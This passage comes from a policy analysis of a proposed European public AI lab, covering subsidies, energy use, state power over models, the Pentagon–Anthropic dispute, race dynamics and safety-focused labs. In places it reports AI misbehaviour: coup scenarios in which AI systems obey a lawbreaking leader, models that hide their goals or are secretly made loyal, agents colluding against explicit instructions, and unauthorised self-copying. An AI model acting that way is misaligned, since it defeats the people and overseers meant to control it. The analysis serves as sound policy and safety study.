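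Ownership matters more for independence than for jobs. A US-owned lab in London pays British salaries and trains British researchers, but the US government could order its parent company to withhold a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June. A fund meant to promote sovereignty should give ownership more weight than a regional development fund would.

Everyday purchasing may matter more than the fund. Darling cites a finding by Britain's competition regulator that restrictive cloud licences cost the country at least 500 million pounds a year in overcharges, as much as the fund's entire budget. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at the University of Cambridge argues that public services buy AI from established technology companies by default, while British suppliers lack the large first customers they need to grow.

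### Should public money come with conditions?

The AI Now Institute wants governments to attach conditions when they provide companies with land, water and energy, as well as money. Companies would have to meet standards on accountability, climate and labour. Governments would write those standards with trade unions, civil society groups and the communities affected, and would publish how well companies complied.

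Conditions on a subsidy can give the public something in return even if the company later leaves. But a strong start-up can usually raise money elsewhere, so if the state's terms are much worse than a private investor's, the companies that still apply may be those that nobody else would fund. The British fund offers market terms and says it wants a "sovereign edge" in a few fields. It rejects a "sovereign wall" because that could make Britain miss out on foreign breakthroughs.

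The American CHIPS Act of 2022 suggests that companies will accept demanding terms if the subsidy is large enough. It barred recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, and those with the largest grants had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Makers of advanced chips still asked for over 70 billion dollars, when the government had set aside 28 billion. The British fund has much less bargaining power because it offers 10 million pounds, which a promising AI company can often raise privately.

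A condition can also be a light burden for a company that already intends to stay. The law firm Bristows notes that other national funds often ask for a commitment to keep research in the country. Israel's innovation agency lets companies move publicly funded know-how abroad, but they may have to repay up to six times the grant. A similar rule in Britain would let a committed company grow freely and give taxpayers some compensation if the company moved away. The rule would be harder to apply to free computing time unless officials put a price on it.

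### Electricity, water and public services

AI Now argues that large-scale AI may be incompatible with Europe's climate goals. Open Future adds that a gigafactory commits a region's land, water and electricity grid for years, and that the Commission acknowledged the environmental effects in its 2025 plan but did not address them. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou cite reports that the Commission was considering environmental exemptions for gigafactories.

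The extra electricity use would be small for Europe but considerable for the places that supply it. If the seven gigafactories needed as much power for their computing as xAI's Memphis campus does, they would draw about 450 megawatts at their minimum full size, or about 4 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 0.2% of the EU's electricity use. But one large site would use as much electricity as 190,000 households, not counting cooling. Bidders may build more than the minimum, and a lab that tried to match Colossus 2 would need more than twice as much power as all seven sites at their minimum size.

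A data centre's water use depends on its cooling system. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but can strain supplies in a dry region, whereas a closed system uses little water but more power. These are good reasons to choose sites carefully and refuse environmental exemptions. They also apply to private data centres, so they count against a public lab only if its computers would add to total water and power use.

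AI Now's other social objection is that pushing AI into the whole public sector could hollow out the state, waste money and violate people's rights. A benefits office that replaces experienced staff with software may be unable to handle claims when the software fails. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and for several years it used a self-learning algorithm to help decide whom to investigate.

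This is an objection to using AI carelessly, whoever built the model. It applies less to EFAI, which plans to do research, than to economists who want Europe to adopt foreign AI as quickly as possible.

### Common ground with market liberals

Public-interest critics and market liberals both doubt that Europe has enough demand for the gigafactories, and both suspect that governments build them for show. At the Amsterdam discussion, Fabian Ferrari called the programme "a spectacle", and Air Street Press might have said the same about Quaero. Both groups also expect well-connected companies to capture subsidies.

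Critics of the subsidies propose opposite remedies. Market liberals want the state to spend less, regulate less and leave investment decisions to people who risk their own money. AI Now wants strict enforcement of regulation alongside public investment, and Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou want public institutions to decide which uses of AI deserve support. Open Future criticises the EU for spreading its money over eleven priority sectors in one programme and fourteen in another. It suggests choosing two or three sectors and accepts that this means "picking winners", which market liberals think governments do badly.

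## Does a government-controlled model concentrate too much power?

Critics who doubt that officials can pick winners mostly fear waste. Some market liberals and AI safety researchers have a more serious worry, that a government with its own frontier model would have too much power over its citizens. Their case is strong when a state takes over its country's leading labs, because that leaves fewer independent ones. It is weaker against EFAI, since it would add a lab to a field that private companies dominate, and seven governments would share control of it.

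Adam Thierer makes the market-liberal case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank. He wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public stakes in the large AI companies. Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and "soft" forms such as partial government stakes.

Critics often treat five separate claims as one. They fear that a government could use its model to spy on people or influence what they read, and that AI workers could free leaders from depending on officials and soldiers. They also expect a state to regulate its own lab badly, and they think a country with a single lab would have no alternative if that lab failed. These claims depend on different conditions, and some have little to do with who owns the lab.

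### Surveillance

Security services have long collected more messages than they could read. East Germany's Stasi employed about 90,000 people, not counting informants, to watch a population of 16 million. A language model removes most of that labour because it can read every message and flag the ones that criticise the government.

The computing would cost surprisingly little. Suppose 80 million people each write or receive 5,000 tokens a day, and a model with 100 billion parameters reads them all. By the rule of thumb for running a model, this takes

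2 × (100 billion) × (80 million × 5,000) = 8 × 10²² operations

a day. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 2,400 chips could keep up, a fifth of EFAI's allowance. At 2.50 euros per GPU-hour, the state would pay around 52 million euros a year, or 65 cents per person.

These figures are alarming, but they weaken the objection to a state-funded lab, because a government can already sort messages with a free downloadable model and does not need a frontier one. It still needs access to the messages, staff willing to run the system, and courts that allow it or that the government can ignore. The EU's AI Act bans some repressive uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it does not cover systems used only for national security.

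A government-owned AI lab could not easily refuse the government's requests. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but a ministry that owned an AI lab could delete such a clause.

### Influence over what people read

Developers decide during training how a model handles questions about politics and history. An owner who wanted to protect a minister could train the model to play down or omit a scandal. A slant is harder to notice in a chatbot than in newspapers, which anyone can compare, because each user gets a private answer. Thierer warns that once governments hold stakes in labs, choices about model design and acceptable answers become political. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads an American free-speech group and fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

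A slanted model has much influence only if many people use it and few of them check its answers elsewhere. A public model that trails the best ones, as the Dutch GPT-NL does, would have little effect on public opinion. The danger would grow if schools and public offices had to use it, or if the government restricted alternatives.

A state can also shape a model's answers without owning the developer. DeepSeek is a private company, but Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and American evaluators found censorship in the company's models. One of Thierer's own examples is Brendan Carr, who chairs the US agency that licenses broadcasters and threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war. Both cases support a general fear of state power over information, but neither shows that public ownership causes the problem.

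European public broadcasting is better evidence about the effects of state ownership. Many public broadcasters have kept their editorial independence under governments of different parties. But in Poland, which is one of EFAI's founders, a new government took control of appointments at the public broadcaster after 2015. Election observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation, concluded in 2020 that the broadcaster had campaigned for the sitting president. A public lab would face the same danger if a new government could easily replace its managers.

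### Leaders who need fewer people

The most extreme claim concerns AI far more capable than today's. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They note that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, and workers can strike. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, that restraint would disappear.

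In one scenario, a country in a tense rivalry rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could help the leader stage a coup. In another scenario, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put presidential instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the president replaces them with more AI systems.

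For any of this to happen, AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, governments would have to give it real authority, and it would have to obey a leader who was breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that developers would face pressure to make military AI follow the law. They wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought the necessary capabilities could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

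A president could stage such a coup without a state-owned lab by buying the systems from a company. Ownership matters less than whether outsiders can tell whom the AI obeys. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them, and a lab's leaders might secretly make a model loyal to themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider this a greater risk from lab leaders than from government officials or foreign adversaries. At a state lab, the leaders might be political appointees, who would have both a developer's technical control and a government's authority.

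### The state as owner and regulator

In May two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state does better as a referee than as the main player. A government with its own lab has reasons to regulate it leniently, because a failed safety test would embarrass the ministers who funded the lab and delay a model they had promised to voters.

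Thierer draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes under pressure to protect the companies it relies on. Kahn later worked at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, and concluded that it had become so protective of the airlines that abolishing it was the only remedy. Those airlines were private, however, so keeping AI labs private would not remove the risk that regulators favour them.

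Public ownership does give governments a more direct way to interfere. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also cites OECD reports that state-owned companies suffer from politically motivated interference by the governments that own them. A government that owned an AI lab could similarly press it to release a model early.

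The conflict is worst when the same officials are responsible for the lab's success and decide its penalties. Governments can separate those jobs. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. France's nuclear safety authority ordered the power company EDF to shut five reactors for checks in 2016, shortly before winter, although the state owned most of EDF.

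The European Commission has not separated its roles so clearly. It both backs EFAI and enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. A lab that only does research may fall outside the Act, but if EFAI released a model, the Commission would have the same conflict of interest as in a state-aid complaint. EFAI's founders could reduce this conflict by inviting inspectors from a country outside the project, such as Britain.

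### One lab or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considers a more drastic plan. Western governments would merge all their countries' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

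They point out that rival labs have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct. Rivals also have to sell their best models widely to keep up, whereas a sole project could keep its best model to itself. And a government can form closer ties with one lab than with several, since the president's time is limited.

Security is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but Hadshar and Davidson expect that it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The project would also have more staff and buildings than any one smaller lab.

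Whether one lab is safer than five depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of a serious failure over ten years, and the failures are independent. With five labs, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and the chance that all five fail is

0.1⁵ = 0.001%

Having five labs instead of one makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be stolen, and one theft is enough to cause harm. But five labs are far safer if one stops working or falls under an autocrat's control, because the public can turn to the others. These failures may not be independent, however, and a government that can pressure all five labs at once removes much of that protection.

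The concentration objection applies when a state lab replaces or absorbs private ones. A public lab that operates alongside them makes a failure at any one lab less serious, though it gives thieves one more target. Whether it also intensifies racing between labs is a separate dispute.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

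The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic to agree within three days or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the government then barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

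The government's supporters argue that elected leaders should decide how the military operates, and Anthropic's executives are indeed unelected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

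The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

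On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, and the September decision stands for now. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

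The dispute shows that a state can put severe pressure on a lab it does not own. The same government also did this in June, when it blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. European governments have strong powers too. French law lets the government requisition goods and services during a serious threat to the country, and that power could cover Mistral as well as a public lab.

Private ownership still made a difference. Anthropic could refuse in public, keep its other customers and take the government to court. The director of a state lab who refused the same request would probably be fired, and the lab could hardly sue its owner for retaliation. But the refusal protected Anthropic's principles more than the public, because Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Competition among labs makes it harder for a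 government to control all AI, but also easier to replace a lab that objects.

### Private power

Supporters of public ownership reply that private labs concentrate power too. Khanna writes that Baig and Annett worry that a handful of companies are building systems that entire economies may soon run on, and that such economic power can turn into political power. Khanna considers the concern legitimate, and strongest for frontier models, where misuse could be catastrophic. But Khanna expects state ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, and doubts that governments can contain a technology that people can already download.

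Davidson and colleagues also treat company executives as a danger. A chief executive could replace employees with obedient AI systems, then tell those systems to make every later model secretly loyal to him or her. Voters, who can remove a government at the next election, have no vote on who runs OpenAI or Anthropic.

A state lab would give control of a frontier model to a government that already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, all of which companies lack. This is a good reason to keep ministers out of the lab's daily management. An independent public lab could reduce the concentration of power in private companies by giving people another model to use and by training experts who can check companies' claims.

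A regulator also needs some authority over the companies it oversees. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a joint European lab, says that Europe finds it increasingly difficult to oversee industries based mainly elsewhere. The EU can block the sale of an American model, but doing so denies its own citizens the product. Some experience of building models would help European regulators ask better questions, though a testing institute could provide much of that experience for far less money.

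### Safeguards

Petropoulos and colleagues would put a board of member states in charge of their lab and add two boards of independent experts. One would check that the work served the lab's mission, and the other would review decisions to enlarge and release models. Both would report publicly, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The experts could therefore embarrass governments but not overrule them, which would restrain only governments that fear bad publicity. The experts would have more influence if they could delay a release until the lab answered their objections.

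Open weights prevent a small group from having a model to itself, and they let outsiders test how it behaves. They do not stop a government from using the model for surveillance, and they give every other government the same capability. Outsiders also cannot easily tell from the weights whether a model was trained to secretly serve someone's interests. Publishing the training data and code, as the Swiss team did with Apertus, gives inspectors much more to examine.

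An audit could also cover computing time. Training a secret model takes a large amount of it, so an auditor who could see what each public supercomputer was doing would have a good chance of noticing the training run. Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs share such information and that independent groups try to make models break their rules. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

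Hadshar and Davidson suggest further limits for a single project. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its founders could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But they consider such rules weaker than competition. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but a government can change a rule it finds inconvenient.

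### Seven governments

A treaty or joint statute is harder to change than a national law, because several governments have to agree. Suppose each of EFAI's seven founders has a 10% chance over ten years of electing leaders who want to misuse the lab. If misuse requires four founders to consent, and elections in different countries are independent, the chance that at least four elect such leaders is about 0.3%, compared with 10% for a lab controlled by a single government. The true figure for EFAI would be higher, since a war or a financial crisis could bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once.

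Joint ownership gives much less protection if each member can take a copy of the model. The chance that at least one of the seven governments wants to misuse its copy is then

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

EFAI could run its most capable models itself and give members access only under agreed rules. If it published them instead, everyone, including non-members, would have a copy, and no government would gain an exclusive advantage.

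Control of the model also depends on voting rules. EU law gives the participating states most of the votes in a consortium like EFAI, so the corporate partners cannot outvote them. But one or two large states could still dominate if votes were based on contributions. A Forethought podcast with guest Hadshar discusses Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as a model for joint AI projects. When Intelsat began in 1964, votes were based on investment, and the United States had about 61% of them.

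Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that a joint project would bring most of its benefits if it had a monopoly on AGI and stopped the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. EFAI would do neither, because the leading labs are American and would stay outside it. But EFAI is also much less dangerous without a monopoly. It would have so little computing power that an official planning a coup would be unlikely to get an exceptionally powerful model from it.

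Shared control does make it less clear who is responsible. Voters know which government to blame if a national lab helps spy on journalists, but if EFAI does, seven governments and the Commission can blame one another, and no national parliament can question all of them. Each founder would also be both an owner and a regulator, so none could regulate with full independence.

The fear of concentrated power is therefore a much better argument about EFAI's rules than against its existence. It would become a stronger argument against the lab itself if governments merged Mistral into EFAI or made public bodies use EFAI's models, or if EFAI discovered a much more powerful method and its members kept it secret.

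## Would another frontier lab make AI more dangerous?

Many of the researchers and campaigners who worry most about an AI catastrophe oppose new frontier labs, public or private, because competition leaves every lab less time to make its models safe. This is a serious argument against a lab close to the lead, but EFAI would start so far behind that it would affect the race mainly through what it published.

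EFAI is only days old, and safety researchers have said little publicly about it, but many of them want the whole industry to slow down. In July, employees of AI companies petitioned the US government for a slowdown after AI models "broke loose", according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). By September, AI companies were stepping up similar calls (Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026)). In a letter to researchers at the leading labs, Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make today's AI possible, describes briefing the UN Security Council on recent incidents (*Bengio* (2026)). He writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave very similar speeches there.

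### How competition cuts into safety work

If a lab finishes a powerful model six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend those months looking for dangerous behaviour and still release first. If a rival is only one month behind, the lab must limit its testing to a month or risk losing customers and the revenue that would pay for its next model.

A lab may also hurry because it thinks its rivals are careless. Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and that people make the same argument about the United States and China. He rejects this argument because he thinks no company, and neither country, is ready to build the technology safely.

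A simple model shows how much difference one more competitor makes. Suppose each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 months behind the leader. With *n* rivals, the closest is on average

12 ÷ (*n* + 1) months

behind. A leader with one rival has six months to spare, and a leader with five has two months. A sixth rival takes away about nine more days. Each new lab of similar strength therefore leaves less time for safety, but in a crowded field the extra harm is small.

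In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more formal model, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions and the first to finish wins everything. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. The model's winner-takes-all assumption is its weak point. Several labs fell behind in 2026 and then recovered, so a lab that pauses for a few months may lose less than the model implies.

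State backing could make a competitor harder to stop, for the same political reasons that a failing national lab is hard to close. If the United States and China agreed to pause, seven European governments would also have to halt a project they had just promoted. At the end of the Paris summit, Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

But governments could stop EFAI more easily than they could stop most private labs, because it will train its models on public computers. The states that own those computers could withdraw its computing time, though doing so would be politically difficult.

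### Does a lab far behind matter?

If the leading lab is one month ahead of its nearest rival, shutting down a lab that is a year behind does not lengthen its lead. EFAI would not shorten anyone's lead by training a bigger language model with one or two per cent of the computing power of the largest American site. On current plans, the race argument applies much better to CFG's 31.5-billion-euro lab, which was meant to compete with the leaders.

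Some European plans do aim for the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, a research funding call for 2027, would fund work on a model with state-of-the-art performance that works well as an agent, and on stronger safety. Bengio currently worries most about agents. He writes that companies have released some that collude with each other against explicit instructions. A team with a fixed budget and a deadline would have to decide how much performance to give up for safety, and evaluators can measure performance more easily than safety.

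In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron reaches a similar conclusion to the safety campaigners, but for different reasons. Caudron, who advises companies and governments on technology and geopolitics, wants Europe to develop useful AI and leave the most powerful models to others. He dismisses the fear that someone else will build them first, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. This argument resembles nuclear deterrence, which works only on people who intend to attack, so it offers little reassurance to people who fear an accident.

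### Publishing methods and models

A small lab can speed up much larger ones by publishing a good idea. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If EFAI published a comparable method, Europe would speed up a race it was hardly competing in.

Published safety research makes AI less dangerous because every lab can use it. But it is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. The technique made models better behaved, and it also helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

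Releasing a model's weights adds a further risk, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. How much danger a new open model adds depends on which models are already free to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December, so a European model a year behind would give attackers little they could not already download. An open model level with the frontier would be much more dangerous, because defenders would lose the months in which they can use the best models to find and repair weaknesses first.

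EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?* points out that the leading labs, which warn of risks to humanity, also want Washington to restrict the open-weight models that undercut their prices. Their financial interest is a good reason to rely on independent tests over company statements, but it doesn't make their warnings false.

EFAI could publish its safety research and older models while keeping its most capable models secure. CFG warned before the launch that even research into reliability would be valuable enough to attract spies. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed running projects with different levels of security side by side, which would let EFAI publish most of its work.

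### Red lines and inspectors

Some safety campaigners call the idea of a CERN for AI a distraction, arguing that the label covers three different projects. A merger of all the leading companies, combined with a pause, might make AI much safer, but the companies would not agree to it. Governments might well build a new European lab, but it would stay two or three generations behind and would not change how the leading companies behave. A centre for safety research could not make anyone use its results.

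Their argument rests on the premises that a catastrophe could be only months or years away and that the world lacks political will and enforcement more than it lacks research. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI could reject the second premise, since inspectors can't enforce a safety standard that nobody knows how to meet, although they could still enforce a ban.

The campaigners want governments to agree on red lines first, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself without permission. An inspection body would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It followed a more general treaty, and governments tightened it in stages. The IAEA fits the proposed order less well, because governments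 founded it in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors of AI would probably focus on computing power, because a frontier training run needs a huge data centre, which is hard to hide from satellites. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests research on chips that report their location and some information about their use without exposing private data, so that countries could verify an agreement. A public lab could therefore help build the tools an inspection body needs. These tools would work less well after training, because a finished model fits on a few disks and, unlike uranium, can be copied while the original stays in place.

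Enforcement would be harder still. The IAEA can report a violation, but it depends on the UN Security Council to impose sanctions, and both leading AI powers have a veto there. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

At a summit in India in February 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a body like the IAEA for AI, and Anthropic's chief executive called for enforceable red lines. The EU also wants global rules, but President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Bengio recalls that the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He doubts that governments will regulate AI strictly enough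 in time.

EFAI's private cash and public computing time are together worth about 410 million euros a year, roughly the IAEA's regular budget. Cancelling EFAI would free enough to pay for a similar agency, but it would not persuade Washington or Beijing to admit inspectors, which is a bigger obstacle than money. The complaint about distraction makes more sense as a point about politicians' attention, although the EU launched a lab and asked for global rules in the same year.

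### Merging the leading labs

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries end the race by pooling their work in one civilian project, which would eventually lead the world in AI. He argues that everyone is exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, so the project should answer to all of humanity and share the benefits widely.

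He argues on practical grounds that a merged project could use both the best security engineer and the best safety researcher. They now work for different labs, and possibly neither works for the one with the most dangerous model. He also argues that the merged project would be so far ahead that it could take its time over safety, and that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely.

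The order of work is central to the plan. The partners would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by the most capable states. Next, they would work on safety and agree on how to develop more powerful models. They would combine their computing power and methods to build those models only after these steps. If they pooled their best methods first, a spy could steal everything from one place.

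If the leading American labs are about a month apart and the best Chinese lab is three months behind them, merging the American labs would increase the time a careful American developer has to spare from one month to three. Even three months may be too little to solve a hard scientific problem. The merged project could extend its lead by pooling chips. Alternatively, China could join the project, which would remove the main rival but require far more trust.

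Brundage is not certain this is the right plan, and he admits that nobody has worked out in detail how to make it attractive to companies and governments. He also warns that close government involvement, which the project would need for security, could lead to capture by the national security state.

His argument gives EFAI little support because he wants to merge several leading labs into one, while EFAI adds a small lab and leaves the others as they are. EFAI would help his plan only if it became a neutral organisation that the leading labs were willing to join.

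### Public labs devoted to safety

Other supporters of public funding accept that the race is dangerous and want a lab that does different work. The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the EU could not rely on foreign, profit-driven companies to make frontier AI safe, or on regulation alone. Its 2025 response on AI in science cites an estimate that AI companies spend about 2% of their research budgets on safety, compared with 50 to 90% in some other industries. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety spending, since a drug company's clinical trials, for example, test both whether a medicine works and whether it is safe.

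CFG also argues that more trustworthy models would sell better, which gives companies a reason to do much of this work themselves. The case for public money is stronger for research with a less obvious market. CFG's examples include making sure AI systems accurately report what they believe, and studying what goes wrong when many systems interact.

Reddel and Pataki expect a public lab to avoid the dangerous competition between companies because it would serve society instead of shareholders. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a safety mission, and former employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a similar one. Both needed ever more money to stay near the frontier, and both now lead the race. A public lab would not need to please investors, but its ministers might want to beat another country. Petropoulos and colleagues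 want their proposed lab to be able one day to advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems, which would make it a competitor too.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* adds that Europe must be able to develop and evaluate frontier systems if it wants to shape international rules, though a testing institute like Britain's could meet much of that need.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is a more direct attempt to separate safety from the race. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it on 16 September. It will open a Berlin office and set up a partnership for sovereign computing power in Canada (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). Germany is funding LawZero while also helping to found EFAI.

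In 2025 Bengio proposed an AI that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. It could supervise an ordinary AI agent by estimating, before each action, the chance that the action would cause harm. Software would block the action if that chance was too high. But the supervisor must understand the plans of an agent that may be more capable than itself, so it might have to be nearly as advanced. Someone could also turn the supervisor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal.

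Bengio writes that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. If it needs frontier-scale computing, its backers will face the same questions about cost and security as EFAI's. They may also have mixed motives. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero as a possible partner in a programme to strengthen sovereign AI and reduce dependence on other countries. A government that pays for safety research to reduce that dependence may be tempted to turn the results into a competitive model.

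### Fewer labs or more?

People who fear an AI race generally want fewer frontier projects, while people who fear concentrated power generally want more. Critics cannot argue at full strength both that a European lab would intensify the race and that it would fail to spread power, because a lab strong enough to put pressure on the leaders would also give the world an alternative to them. A lab too weak to matter in the race would do little to spread power.

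The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a single merged project had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and a 5% chance of helping someone seize power illegally, while with several competing labs the chances were 6% and 1%. The total is about 7% either way. Doubling both accident estimates would make the merged project safer, at about 9% against 13%, while doubling both estimates for a seizure of power would make several labs safer, at about 8% against 12%.

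Common limits could reduce both dangers. If inspectors held every lab to the same red lines, a careful lab would lose less by waiting, and no single organisation would control all the best models. The inspection plan therefore has an advantage over Brundage's merger, if governments will accept it.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* lists loss of control over AI among the threats to Europe. It favours guaranteed access to foreign models, which would avoid adding another competitor. But Europe would then rely on the same few companies, which would be a problem if one of them, or its government, abused its position.

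## What would critics fund instead?

Critics of a European lab have proposed other uses for the money. Most of their proposals would help companies and public bodies use foreign AI. Some need little money, and these are worth adopting whether or not Europe builds a lab. The most ambitious would invite American firms to build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access to their models, and it could cost far more than a lab. None of the proposals would have given Europeans access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June.

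### The second-mover strategy

In *The smart second mover* (July 2025), Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo set out the plan to adopt foreign AI. They compare Europe with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which grew rich by applying technology that Britain had developed. Europe has a large market, skilled workers and strong makers of machinery, medicines and cars, all of which could gain from AI no matter who builds the models.

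Critics would start by removing the AI Act's provisions on manufacturing and health care, along with EU privacy law's limits on fully automated decisions. Regulators would step in after harm occurred, and rules would expire unless someone showed they were needed.

Critics want stricter rules for the companies that sell models. Each seller would have to offer a standard interface and let customers take their data to a rival. The precedent is an EU payments law that made banks open their systems to other firms, so new financial companies could start without building a bank. Manufacturers would also pool anonymised production data, and hospitals would pool patient records, to create training data that no single company could collect.

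The last large item is tax relief for companies that build AI into their work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put no price on it. Suppose European companies spend 40 billion euros a year on this, and a 25% tax credit, the rate of the Irish research credit they cite, raises the total to 50 billion. Governments would give up

25% × €50 billion = €12.5 billion

a year to gain 10 billion of extra spending. That is more than the 7.2 billion a year that CFG's lab would cost, because most of the credit would reward spending that companies had already planned. A credit for increases in spending alone would be cheaper. The EU's existing adoption programme, Apply AI, has a budget of only 1 billion euros, according to Euronews (2026).

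### Public bodies as early customers

In *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo call their first plan incomplete. They had assumed that once Europe removed the obstacles, companies would emerge to turn general-purpose models into products for particular industries. They now want hospitals, schools, tax offices and armed forces to be these companies' first customers. Large digital companies would pay a new tax, but could settle part of it by investing in joint ventures with European partners.

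Garicano and Saa-Requejo model the purchasing on Ukraine, which had seven drone makers before the 2022 invasion and more than 500 by 2025. The government promised to buy drones, and unit commanders chose which ones. They admit that war gave those buyers a strong reason to choose well. A hospital that buys a poor scheduling tool finds out more slowly, and the consequences are less severe.

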